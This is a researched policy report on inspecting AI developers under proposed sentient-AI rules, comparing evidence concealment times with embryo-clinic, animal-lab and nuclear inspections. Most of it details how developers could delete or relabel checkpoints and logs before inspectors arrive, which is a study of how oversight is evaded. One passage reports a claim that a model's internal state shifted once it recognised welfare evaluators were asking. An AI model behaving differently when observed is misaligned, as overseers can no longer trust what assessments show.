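# Unannounced and short-notice inspection of AI developers when digital evidence can be altered or deleted

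## What inspectors of an AI developer would look for, and the kinds of notice

In an inspection, officials visit a workplace to check whether the people who run it are complying with a law, a licence or a treaty. National regulators inspect fertility clinics and animal laboratories, and international teams inspect weapons sites. Some philosophers now argue that governments should ban or license the creation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can feel. A regulator enforcing such a rule would have to inspect AI developers. Much of the evidence would be computer files, which staff can copy, alter or erase in minutes, while a frozen embryo or a missile takes longer to hide. How much a visit can establish therefore depends on how much notice the developer gets and which records it must already be keeping.

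No country has an inspectorate for AI sentience, so ideas about how one would work currently come only from proposals and from analogies with existing inspections.

### What a rule on sentient AI would forbid

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. The strictest proposal is from Metzinger (2021), who called in *Artificial Suffering* for a worldwide ban until 2050 on any research that aims to create "synthetic phenomenology" (conscious experience in artificial systems) or that "indirectly and knowingly risks" creating it. Metzinger argued that nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on a huge scale, because science has no good theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to both machines and animals. Creating such suffering might also be impossible to undo. Metzinger also proposed a research programme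 whose results could end the ban before 2050 or extend it.

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, thinks the moratorium is worth discussing but doubts that anyone can draw its boundary. Suppose governments banned only the clearest routes to sentience: copying an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron, evolving virtual nervous systems, or building a minimal version of what some theory of consciousness describes. The ban would cover some very simple programs but miss large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, whose possible sentience people actually argue about. If it covered those models too, it would cover almost the whole industry.

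Birch's alternative is to require a licence for any company that tries to create a "sentience candidate", or whose work carries even a small risk of creating one. A sentience candidate is a system for which the evidence suggests a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers could not responsibly ignore. To get the licence, the company would sign up to a code of practice. Birch tentatively suggests that the code should require companies to write a rationale weighing benefits against risks, have an independent panel review it, immediately publish any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals, and disclose how many candidates their work produces and of what type. Birch admits that the boundary problem applies here too, but a wide boundary is less of a burden when companies have to follow a code than when they have to stop work. A licence is probably also easier for an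 inspector to enforce, because the company has to make written statements that someone can check.

Most later proposals stop short of a full ban. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, offer five voluntary principles, under which organisations would build conscious systems only under strict conditions, in phases and with independently audited assessments. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) lists a temporary moratorium among the options, along with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "excluded middle" policy, under which companies would mass-produce only systems that experts clearly agree are sentient or clearly agree are not. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) says a global ban may be unrealistic and suggests that well-chosen prohibitions might secure most of its benefits. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness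 Research* (2026) assumes that nobody can guarantee that uncertain cases will never arise, and proposes graduated protections for them. Of these measures, the audits in Butlin and Lappas's scheme are the closest to an inspection, but they would be voluntary.

One recent project is an example of the work such a rule might cover. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (Will, Mitch and colleagues, June 2026) describes an announcement by Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, that it had emulated a whole fruit-fly brain in a simulated body. A critic, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, replied that the demonstration joins existing brain and body models, and that the body simulation drives the behaviour rather than the wiring of the brain. Eon's chief executive said that the company keeps each simulation as short as possible, partly out of caution about what the digital fly might be experiencing.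 Inspectors would have to check the code to see what drives the fly and the run logs to see how long each simulation lasted, because watching the demonstration could not settle either point.

Legislators have so far taken other approaches. The Missouri Senate's *SB 1474* (2026) would declare AI systems non-sentient. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would create a US federal agency to monitor the most advanced AI systems at every stage of their life, but the bill bans superhuman capability and does not address sentience. For *Digital minds governance* (2026), Caviola and Smith interviewed 29 experts on the subject between February and April 2026, and almost all opposed legislating at this stage.

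Institutions are correspondingly underdeveloped. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on their preparedness for sentient AI, and the United Kingdom came top with 49 points out of 100. Language models produced the initial scores, which reviewers then revised. A country's score often changed by several points when the scoring was repeated, so the exact ranking means little. But even the UK's highest score across repeated runs was well below the 60 points that Rost sets for "moderately prepared".

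### The evidence inside a developer

The evidence an inspector would look for depends on how the rule is worded. The inspector would need the code if the rule bans a particular design, but proof of what people knew if it bans knowingly taking a risk.

Inspectors would often look mainly for checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), often with the data needed to resume training. A checkpoint that the developer did not declare points to an undeclared training run. A checkpoint also lets specialists examine the trained model itself, and Birch gives two reasons why they would have to do so to find out whether the model can feel. First, a large model can pick up algorithms in training that its programmers never intended, so its design does not settle the question. Second, a model trained on human writing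 can imitate the signs of feeling without feeling anything, which Birch calls the gaming problem, so its conversation does not settle the question either.

Birch therefore wants investigators to look inside models for "deep computational markers". One example is a global workspace, a shared hub through which specialised parts of a system broadcast information to the rest. A model might develop one without anyone building it in. In 2024 Birch judged that nobody could yet find such markers reliably. Will and colleagues report that the AI developer Anthropic has since identified 171 internal patterns in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and affect the model's behaviour, though the company does not claim that Claude feels anything. An inspector's specialists could search a checkpoint for patterns of that kind. Whether the patterns amount to sentience would still depend on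 which theory of consciousness is right.

Questioning the model is a weak substitute. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has criticised Anthropic's welfare assessments, saying that probes of a model's internal state showed it as markedly happier once it recognised that the welfare team was asking. If he is right, a model's answers can change in response to an inspection however little notice the developer gets.

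Training logs are software records of a training run's times, settings, hardware and progress. Inspectors could use them to find a run that the developer never declared, or one much larger than it declared. Size matters under the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures from developers themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking whether developers disclosed the relevant runs. Cloud billing records and a site's power consumption offer a partial check from outside. But a developer that trains in its own data centre receives no cloud bill, and power use alone cannot distinguish training from, say, a climate simulation.

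Experiment records are the plans, settings, results and notes that document what researchers tried and why. They could show that a team was aiming at a feature that some theory links to consciousness, or that it saw a marker of sentience and did not report it. The code history lists every change to a program, with its date and author. It could show that an engineer added a prohibited design feature in March and removed it the week before a visit. The history is useful only if it belongs to the program the developer actually runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes checking that developers are running authorised code among the tasks of an on-site inspection.

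Access records are a form of audit trail that lists who opened, copied, moved or deleted which file, and when. An inspector would check them for signs of tampering as much as for signs of the original offence. For example, they could show that someone moved a checkpoint out of the company's storage an hour after a visit was announced.

Internal messages (email, chat and shared documents) are evidence of what people believed and intended. They could decide a case under Metzinger's wording, because research that only indirectly risks creating consciousness falls under the ban if the researchers know of the risk. Birch objects to that condition because a drunk driver who sincerely believes he is driving safely is still reckless. If a legislature agreed with Birch and dropped the word "knowingly", messages would become less important to inspectors and checkpoints more important.

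Staff testimony, meaning what employees say in interviews, can point inspectors to work that left no file where they looked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the people who would probably know of a large undeclared project: the researchers and engineers on it, the officials who ordered it, and the staff who manage the computers. For a secret data centre, it adds builders, security guards, chip suppliers, and finance and legal staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and protection for whistleblowers that could extend to asylum. Both works concern treaties between states on AI in general. A national inspector of sentience rules would face smaller stakes and probably less frightened witnesses, but would have the same reason to talk to staff, which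 is that deleting a file is easier than making a whole team forget a project. An employer can still coach or intimidate its witnesses.

Each kind of evidence can fail in a different way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists concealed code and doctored logs among the likely evasions. It also lists the simplest one, which is to finish the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Overlapping records are the inspector's main protection. Someone who falsifies a training log must also make the access records, code history and electricity bill match it, and keep colleagues who were there from contradicting it.

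### Kinds of notice, and warning time

In an announced inspection, the developer knows the date days or weeks ahead. In a short-notice inspection, inspectors arrive hours or a few days after notifying the developer. In an unannounced inspection, the developer finds out when the inspectors arrive. The UK's regulator of fertility clinics and embryo research, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), chooses among the three depending on the situation, according to its *How we regulate*.

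A for-cause inspection responds to a specific suspicion, complaint or incident, and it can come with any length of notice. A routine inspection follows a calendar. The law requires an inspection of each British fertility clinic every two years, and the HFEA inspects more often after an incident or a complaint. A fixed calendar gives some warning, because a clinic last inspected 23 months ago can guess that another inspection is due.

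What matters for the evidence is warning time, the interval between the moment the developer learns of the inspection and the moment the inspectors secure the evidence. It is a sum:

warning time = formal notice + wait at the door + time to find and secure the right system

An unannounced visit eliminates formal notice, but the company still has some warning before the inspectors secure the evidence. Suppose a receptionist keeps the inspectors in the lobby for fifteen minutes while she calls the company's lawyer. They then need half an hour to find an administrator who knows where the checkpoints are and has the rights to lock the storage, and locking it takes another fifteen minutes. These figures are invented but plausible, and they add up to an hour of warning. During that hour, an employee at home with the right password can do as much damage as one in the building. The warning is longest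 for the system that the inspectors reach last.

The warning time can be compared with the concealment time, which is how long someone needs to remove, alter or disguise a given piece of evidence. If concealment takes longer than the warning lasts, inspectors should find the evidence or catch someone hiding it. Deleting a single checkpoint can be very quick, but making the logs, access records, code history and staff's memories match a false account takes far longer and may be impossible. Inspectors who arrive unannounced can therefore be too late to find the checkpoint but still find the contradictions left by its removal.

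### Three purposes of a visit

Inspectors may visit to observe ordinary conditions, check a developer's declarations or catch deliberate concealment. Notice that does no harm to one of these purposes can defeat another.

Ordinary conditions are the developer's daily practice, such as whether the team runs the sentience tests that its code of practice requires, who can copy the weights, and whether anyone reports odd behaviour by a model and anyone reads the reports. With two weeks' notice, a manager can run the overdue tests, tighten the permissions and brief the staff. A regulator may welcome the improvement, but it then sees what the developer can do and learns less about what it usually does. Some lapses would still show, because six months of missing test results are hard to supply in two weeks without false dates.

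Inspectors check declarations by comparing what the developer has told the regulator with its records. If a licence holder has declared four training runs, the inspectors count the runs in the logs and match them with checkpoints and bills. Notice helps because it gives the developer time to assemble the people who understand the records and to arrange access that protects its trade secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes inspections that would let inspectors see enough to rule out an unauthorised run without seeing exactly what tasks the computers perform. But if the developer can still rewrite its records, two weeks' notice would also let it adjust the logs to fit the declaration.

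Unannounced visits are most useful against a developer that is deliberately hiding a project, because that developer would gain the most from notice. But surprise only helps inspectors secure evidence that is within their reach when they arrive. If the developer keeps the forbidden checkpoint in another company's cloud account, or has moved the whole project to an unregistered firm, inspectors could arrive unannounced and still find nothing. They would first need a lead, such as an unexplained bill or an employee willing to talk. An employee who can name the account or the machine also shortens the search, which gives the developer less time to react.

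## How quickly digital evidence can disappear, and what remains

If a developer is willing to destroy evidence, inspectors can count on finding an item only if its concealment time is longer than the warning time, or if a copy or trace of it exists somewhere the developer cannot reach. A real visit may turn up more, because people forget files and make mistakes, but a regulator cannot plan on it. The concealment time for a checkpoint can be very short.

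### Moving a checkpoint

The time someone needs to copy a model out of a building depends on the model's size and the speed of the connection:

transfer time (seconds) = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ link speed (bits per second)

A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits at 8 bits per byte. A connection that carries 100 gigabits per second would transfer it in 160 seconds, before inspectors had finished signing in.

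A developer that wants to resume training has to keep more than the weights. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that, under a common training method, a resumable checkpoint contains the two-byte weights, a more precise four-byte copy of them, and two four-byte running averages that help determine how far each weight should move at the next step. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, so the trillion-parameter model's checkpoint is 14 terabytes and takes about 19 minutes over the same link. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a similar figure, 13.8 terabytes, for a real model of that size.

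These times assume that the link runs at full speed with no other traffic and that the storage at both ends can keep up. Real links and storage vary a lot, and on a 10-gigabit link the weights would take 27 minutes and the full checkpoint just over three hours. Checkpoint size also depends on the format. The checkpoints in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) need only 12 bytes per parameter because the software rebuilds the low-precision weights after loading, which would cut the full checkpoint's 19 minutes to 16.

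Copying within a data centre is often faster than copying out of it. The 2021 system wrote checkpoints at 273 gigabytes per second, so saving all 13.8 terabytes would take under a minute. The machines in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) have a nominal network capacity of 100 gigabytes per second per chip, eight times the capacity of the link assumed above. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that saving a full 923-gigabyte checkpoint of a smaller model to a machine's own drives took about 70 seconds. The weights alone came to about 225 gigabytes, which would cross the 100-gigabit link in 18 seconds.

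If inspectors spent fifteen minutes in the lobby before locking the storage, the developer could have sent out the trillion-parameter model's weights but would need a few more minutes to send a full checkpoint. In an hour it could send three full checkpoints, but a training run usually saves many. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues with a model of only eight billion parameters, the checkpoints took up about 1,800 gigabytes, enough for about sixteen saves. Sending sixteen full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take about five hours, so a developer with an hour's warning would have to abandon or delete most of them.

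### Deleting, altering and relabelling

A developer that moves a model to another location still has it, but the transfer may appear in network records, and inspectors might later find the copy. Deleting it is quicker and creates no new copy, but the developer loses a model that may have taken months of computing to train. A developer might accept that loss for a finished experiment but not for its best product.

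Altering a record means changing its content, such as the size of a run in a training log. Changing one number takes seconds, but the developer's other records then have to match it. If the log is tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it are detectable, a single edit may be enough to expose the developer.

Relabelling leaves the file in place but misdescribes it. A developer might call a forbidden checkpoint an old backup, or show inspectors a harmless model and tell them it is the one in use. This takes almost no time and moves no data, so network records would not reveal it. Inspectors can detect a false name if they already have the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, because renaming a file does not change its hash. Detecting a substituted model is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests testing the model inside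 a secured part of the chip, which could confirm that its code and weights match those used in training or deployment. Existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a hostile state, but a company would probably have fewer ways to break their security.

### Destroying the key

Ordinary deletion can leave data behind. Flash drives, for example, contain spare memory cells that the user cannot address, so even overwriting the whole drive may miss some old data. Encryption can make this leftover data useless to an inspector.

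The current US standard on erasing storage is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in September 2025 as SP 800-88 Revision 2. Its ordinary purpose is to stop secrets from leaking out of discarded or reused equipment. One method it covers is cryptographic erasure. An encrypted drive holds only scrambled data, which can't be read without a key, a secret string that is tiny compared with the files it protects. Destroying every copy of the key makes the data unreadable without altering the data itself.

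In their July 2025 public draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that recovering data after cryptographic erasure would mean breaking the encryption, and that the erasure typically takes "a fraction of a second". File size makes no difference, so a 14-terabyte checkpoint becomes unreadable as fast as a one-page memo. They also note that cryptographic erasure may be the only thorough option for rented cloud storage, since the customer cannot access the physical drives.

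The method may fail if someone stored the data before turning encryption on. It also fails if another copy of the key or the data exists, such as in a backup or in escrow with a third party. According to NIST, the final version adds guidance on when organisations may rely on keys that someone else manages.

A government could require developers to deposit copies of their encryption keys with a third party. Destroying the key on site would then not destroy the evidence, and the developer would have to overwrite the data itself, which takes longer the more data there is. The deposit would also create a security risk, because a thief who obtained both the key and the encrypted files could read the weights.

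### What is slower to remove

Backups are the best substitute for a lost checkpoint. If an outside firm holds one from before the visit, inspectors can establish exactly what the model was when the backup was made, and specialists can examine it, but inspectors cannot rule out a later version. A backup may also not exist. In *FlashNext-RL*, the full checkpoint was saved only to the training machine's own drives, for speed, and replacing the machine would have meant losing it. If such a checkpoint were missing, inspectors could not infer that anyone had hidden it unless a retention rule required the developer to keep it.

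Contractors, outside evaluators and business customers may also hold copies of the weights. These are about as informative as a backup, although a partner that depends on the developer for income may be slow to hand them over. Engineers often have the whole code history on their laptops, and message recipients have their own copies of what was sent. Inspectors can use these copies to prove what someone wrote and when.

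A later model can also be evidence of an earlier one. Training in *FlashNext-RL* left some parts of the model unchanged, and the software linked to the base model's files for those parts. Inspectors who found identical parts in a declared model could show which earlier model it came from, if they had a copy or hash of the earlier model to compare.

A developer that rents its computers cannot delete the cloud company's own records of machines, hours, storage and outgoing data. Inspectors could learn from these records, for example, that a customer used 3,000 chips for four months and then stored 14 terabytes, but not what the customer trained, because a permitted run of the same size would leave the same records.

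The developer's network provider may also have traffic records. Inspectors could use these to show, for example, that 14 terabytes left on the morning of the visit and where the data went. Encryption would hide the content, but inspectors would know whom to ask next. Transfers within the developer's data centre would appear only in the developer's own records, if anywhere.

Power records are weaker evidence. If a developer deleted its own records, the electricity supplier would still have meter readings, but those usually cover a whole site. Power use alone is also a poor guide to what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that temporary access to the code could help, because inspectors could then measure how known tasks appear in power readings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes sensors that would check whether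 declared work adds up to the total computing a site performed, but this method still has unsolved technical problems, and somebody would have to install the sensors before the visit.

Hardware takes much longer to hide than data. A trillion-parameter model in 2021 ran on 3,072 chips in 384 servers, and the tests in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* used up to 12,288 chips, four to a machine. A developer cannot remove that many machines while inspectors wait to enter.

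Inspectors can count a site's chips to work out the most computation it could have used for training. The 2021 cluster performed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, it would need about 230 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for extra duties. If inspectors can account for all but thirty days of the cluster's time, the cluster cannot have completed a secret run of that size in those thirty days.

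*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version of this called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier re-runs part of the declared work, and the chip-hours not accounted for must be too few for a violation. The calculation misses chips at undeclared sites and runs split across several sites. It is also nearly useless against a small project. A minimal program built to fit some theory of consciousness might need only a handful of chips, and any large developer would have enough spare capacity to run it.

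An employee ordered to delete a file in a hurry can learn from the order that the file mattered. Witnesses can also explain what a project was for, which nobody can work out from chips and bills. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well people can lie. Witnesses also cannot reproduce deleted weights, so specialists would still have no model to examine for markers of sentience.

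### Uranium particles at cleaned sites

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes rely on traces left by the forbidden material, an advantage that inspectors of AI developers would lack. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran had made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It said that nobody had tested the parts with nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited the workshop in March. In July Iran refused to let them take environmental samples, typically surface wipes that a laboratory checks for microscopic particles, but it agreed in August.

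By then there had been "considerable modification of the premises" since March, according to the IAEA's August 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which warns that this might make the sampling less accurate. Iran said it was converting a store into a laboratory. The samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran admitted testing centrifuges at the workshop with uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The tests accounted for 1.9 kilograms of missing gas, which Iran had earlier attributed to leaking valves.

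The evidence survived the five months between the first visit and the sampling, despite building work during that time. But Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA had to investigate where those parts came from, because particles can prove that a certain kind of uranium reached a room but not who enriched it.

Clean-up sometimes succeeds. Iran cleared and levelled Lavisan-Shian so extensively in 2003 and 2004 that the IAEA later saw no value in going back. But the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts that inspectors found uranium particles in 2020 at Varamin, another Iranian site, where most of the buildings had been demolished in 2004. Inspectors also found particles at Turquzabad, about three months after satellite images first showed people scraping the ground. Iran denies any nuclear activity at Varamin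 and Turquzabad, and in 2025 it attributed contamination to sabotage or some other malicious act.

Handling uranium can shed dust, and particles survive because the operator cannot see where the dust has gone and has to clean or remove every surface it might have reached. The mix of uranium isotopes in a particle also helps show how the material was processed. Reading or copying a file leaves no comparable residue. The usual traces are those that someone has configured computers to keep, such as access records and nightly backups, and the developer mostly decides which systems keep them and for how long. Once the encryption key is gone, any remnants of the encrypted file are unreadable.

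A developer that trained on its own machines, kept few logs and destroyed its keys might therefore leave no file that could identify the model. It would still have the chips, the electricity bill and the staff. If regulators want digital evidence that lasts as the dust does, they have to require the developer to create it before anyone has a reason to delete it.

### Evidence types compared

The table assumes a developer with full control of its own systems. Except for the transfer times calculated above, the concealment times are rough estimates.

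| Evidence | Concealment time | Possible independent copy | What the copy can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter checkpoint | Under a second by destroying all keys; 160 seconds to move the weights, or 19 minutes for everything, at 100 gigabits per second | Outside backup or partner's copy | What the model was on that date, but not whether later versions exist |
| Training logs | Seconds to delete; days or more to falsify consistently | Cloud company's usage records | When and how much computing took place, but not which model it produced |
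| Code history | Minutes on a central server; longer if engineers have copies | Copies held by contractors or a code-hosting company | Which features the code had and when, but not that anyone ran it |
| Internal messages | Seconds on the company's server | Recipients outside the company | What someone wrote and when |
| Record of a large outgoing transfer | Minutes in the developer's own logs | Network operator's traffic records | The volume, time and destination, but not the encrypted content |
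| Power use | Minutes to alter the developer's own readings | Electricity supplier's meter data | How much power the site used, but not for what |
| Thousands of chips | Days or weeks to remove | Suppliers' sales and delivery records | How much the developer could have trained, but not what it did train |
| Staff knowledge | No reliable way to erase it, though an employer can coach or intimidate | Former employees and contractors | That a project existed and what it was for, if the witness is truthful |

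## Notice in embryo clinics and animal laboratories

Embryos and laboratory animals are harder to hide than files, which may make it less risky to give notice of inspections. Their UK regulators have made nearly opposite choices about notice. The HFEA makes most of its visits to fertility clinics unannounced. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU), the part of the Home Office that regulates animal research in England, Scotland and Wales, announces most of its inspections, which it calls audits.

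### How the HFEA inspects a clinic

The two-year inspection rule comes from Schedule 3B of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. A standard licence lasts four years. A clinic therefore has a full inspection when its licence comes up for renewal and an interim inspection within the next two years, according to the HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2021/2022*. The interim inspection covers only certain areas of practice.

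Under its *Inspection strategy*, the HFEA asks a clinic for documents about 12 weeks before a visit, and the clinic usually has four weeks to send them. Inspectors then have eight weeks to read the documents, ask for more if something worries them and decide what they need to see in person. A clinic that does not supply everything may be in breach of the 1990 Act. The HFEA adopted this method after the Covid-19 pandemic, partly to shorten the time inspectors spend on site.

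Clinics know the date of a renewal inspection in advance. Interim inspections are unannounced, but the HFEA gives two weeks' notice to smaller clinics and those that operate only on specific days. Without notice, an inspector could easily arrive on a day when such a clinic is closed.

Inspectors ask a clinic for documents before an unannounced visit, so the clinic knows that a visit is coming but not the day. If the usual timetable applies, a clinic that receives the request in January can expect inspectors around April. It can tidy its paperwork for the desk review, but it would have to keep its laboratory fit for inspection for weeks, and a clinic that can do that is close to complying anyway. The HFEA says the purpose of the visit is to see the clinic "as it operates on a normal day".

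The clinic also describes its own practices in the advance documents, and inspectors may check that description on site against a small number of patient records. If a clinic has written that it holds valid consent for every embryo in storage, for example, an inspector can pick some patients and ask for their consent forms. The clinic has had weeks to polish its summary, but it would have to correct every file to be sure of passing.

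Clinics also know roughly what inspectors will look at, because the regulator publishes its interim themes. In its January 2026 newsletter, the HFEA announced new themes: consent to storage and to legal parenthood; the import and export of eggs, sperm and embryos; and clinics' use of AI, including how they validate AI tools and train staff to use them. For imports and exports, inspectors ask beforehand for the clinic's own audit. Publishing the themes probably improves compliance on those subjects, but inspectors may learn less about how clinics behave when the clinics don't know what will be checked.

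The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) records 136 active clinics and research establishments, and 92 inspections in the year to March 2026, up from 88 the year before. The HFEA's *The fertility sector 2024/25* (2025) divides the earlier year's 88 inspections into 3 initial inspections, 24 renewals, 55 interims and 6 additional visits for changes such as new premises. It lists one interim as announced and one as short-notice. If the other 53 were unannounced, in line with the policy, then about 60% of all inspections that year were unannounced. The share was probably lower in 2025–26, because the HFEA processed 50 licence renewals that year, about twice as many as before.

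The HFEA inspects poorly performing clinics more often. Under its *Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, inspectors score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from one to five. A score below five indicates a four-year licence, and a score of 15 or 16 indicates a one-year licence, so riskier clinics face renewal inspections sooner. Inspectors can also recommend additional visits, announced or unannounced. They treat an attempt to mislead them as an aggravating factor when they set the score.

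### What inspectors may do on arrival

Schedule 3B lets HFEA inspectors enter licensed premises "at any reasonable time", without a warrant. They may examine equipment, copy records, watch the licensed work and require people to give them the help they need. They may also enter certain premises of third parties that work with the clinic. If they suspect a crime, they can ask a magistrate for a warrant to search by force.

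Inspectors may seize anything on the premises that they reasonably believe they need for a licensing decision, and take whatever steps seem necessary to preserve it or stop anyone interfering with it. Anyone who intentionally obstructs them commits an offence and can be fined.

The Act lets inspectors demand records "in a visible and legible form", so Parliament plainly had electronic records in mind. A printout suits a consent form but would be little use for a checkpoint, which can contain up to a trillion numbers. Inspectors of an AI developer would need a working copy and computers able to run it. The power to seize and preserve also applies to things "on the premises", and a developer's checkpoints may be in a data centre hundreds of miles from the office being inspected. Drafters of a sentience law who borrowed this wording would have to specify whether it covers remote servers.

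The HFEA's powers also depend on the licence. Apricity, a "virtual clinic" that arranged fertility treatment online without an HFEA licence, closed in December 2024, and some patients reported losing thousands of pounds. The HFEA says it cannot take enforcement action against services outside the 1990 Act, and that its effective tools are inspecting and licensing clinics. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a developer that never applied for a licence, however much notice the regulator gave before inspections.

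### How ASRU audits a laboratory

British animal research requires separate licences for the person, the project and the place. At the end of 2024, the Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU) regulated 134 licensed establishments, including universities, drug companies and contract laboratories. It audited 68 of them that year, and 10 of the audits (15%) were unannounced. Inspectors carried out five remotely, for instance where the establishment had no physical facilities.

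ASRU chooses which establishments to audit based on risk, considering each one's record, any information about a possible breach, the number and species of its animals, and the number and type of its procedures. A typical audit takes one day and involves one to three inspectors. They check rooms and cages, and assess whether the establishment's systems would prevent a breach and whether the people named on its licence understand their duties. Two of the 2024 audits were for-cause audits, which ASRU uses when it cannot otherwise confirm the cause of a breach or when a whistleblower has contacted it. For-cause audits last at least a day and need at least two inspectors.

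The Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU) describes its audits as "primarily supportive" and more educational than punitive. Until July 2021, it assigned each inspector to particular establishments. It then separated licensing from compliance and replaced its inspection programme with audits. ASRU's *Annual report 2022* says the new system introduced documented audit reports. The HFEA still gives each inspector a set of clinics, on the grounds that this builds knowledge and good working relationships. An inspector who knows a site can spot what has changed since the last visit, but may also be more forgiving.

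Unannounced audits have been rare for several years. *Animal Experiments* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, reports 10 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Sarah Jones, the Home Office minister who gave the answer, had promised eight days earlier that ASRU "will increase" the number. She said the inspectorate was growing from an average of 14.5 inspectors in 2023 to 22 by March 2026, but set no target for unannounced audits.

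In November 2025 ASRU carried out an announced audit of MBR Acres, a company that breeds beagles for research. According to Jones (2026), in *MBR Acres*, the inspectors found a little rust on a surface, some damage to the floor of a walkway and a loose piece of drain cover. The site may have been in good order, but an announced audit would look much the same at a site that had corrected ordinary lapses in care before the inspectors came. Staff can clean a dirty cage in minutes but need longer to repair a worn floor.

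### Who finds the breaches

In 2024 ASRU closed 146 cases as confirmed breaches, at 45 establishments. Its annual report gives the way each case first came to light.

| How ASRU learned of the breach | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The establishment reported a possible breach | 101 | 69% |
| A project licence holder sent a required notification | 36 | 25% |
| Audit | 4 | 3% |
| ASRU's licensing team | 3 | 2% |
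| ASRU's regulatory advice team | 1 | Under 1% |
| The establishment's return of procedures | 1 | Under 1% |

A standard licence condition requires the notifications in the second row. A project's licence limits how much the animals may suffer, and the licence holder must tell ASRU as soon as possible if the project has exceeded, or is likely to exceed, that limit or another control. ASRU received 2,466 of these reports in 2024. Many such reports concern unexpected events that broke no rule. But the first two rows together show that 137 of the 146 cases (94%) began with information from the laboratories themselves.

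According to a parliamentary question published by Parallel Parliament, establishments reported over 95% of breaches themselves between 2019 and 2021. Much of the fall to 69% could come from counting the required notifications separately.

Critics see the figures as a sign that inspection is failing. In a Commons debate in February 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit* (2026), the MP Seamus Logan said that a system in which audits found only 3% of breaches could "hardly be described as a robust inspection system". Another MP worried that far more breaches occurred than were reported. Jones, replying for the government, said that whether ASRU did enough unannounced audits was an important question, and agreed to look into it.

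Audits may also have found a low share of the breaches simply because inspectors are rarely on site. Staff are there every working day, while inspectors visit for one day every two years on average. If each of the 134 establishments works 250 days a year, the 68 audits covered about 0.2% of their working days. Finding 3% of the breaches in that time is not obviously a poor result, although inspectors can also find problems that began long before they arrived.

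Most of the breaches in the report were also brief. In one case, staff left a mouse in a new cage without food for three days. With one audit every two years, the chance that an audit would fall within those three days is about 0.4%. Auditing without notice would hardly change that figure, but more frequent audits would raise it in proportion. An inspectorate has to rely on staff to notice and report short events.

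Two of the cases that the report says were found at audit concerned records. Inspectors found administrative problems at one establishment and found that another had no register of killed animals. Audits are well suited to finding missing records, because the records stay missing until someone looks. ASRU does not separately report how many breaches were found at unannounced audits, so its figures cannot show how much surprise adds to detection.

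Comparing ASRU's results with the HFEA's also does not show whether unannounced visits find more problems. HFEA inspectors found 131 "non-compliances" in 2024/25, or about 1.5 per inspection, compared with one confirmed breach for every 17 ASRU audits. The HFEA makes far more unannounced visits, but it also counts differently. Its total includes 62 shortfalls in the lowest of three grades, while ASRU counts only breaches that it has investigated and confirmed. The rust and floor damage at MBR Acres would not appear in ASRU's total.

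Clinics also report far more than inspectors find. They reported 792 incidents in the same year, up from 581. These are things that went wrong, such as an email sent to the wrong patient, and many would not be breaches. The HFEA welcomed the rise and suggested that clinics might be reporting more diligently after serious incidents at two clinics the year before. It also warned that the 42 clinics that reported nothing were not necessarily safer. A regulator that depends on self-reporting can't easily tell whether such a clinic had no incidents or failed to report them, and visiting is one way to find out.

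### Rules in the European Union and the United States

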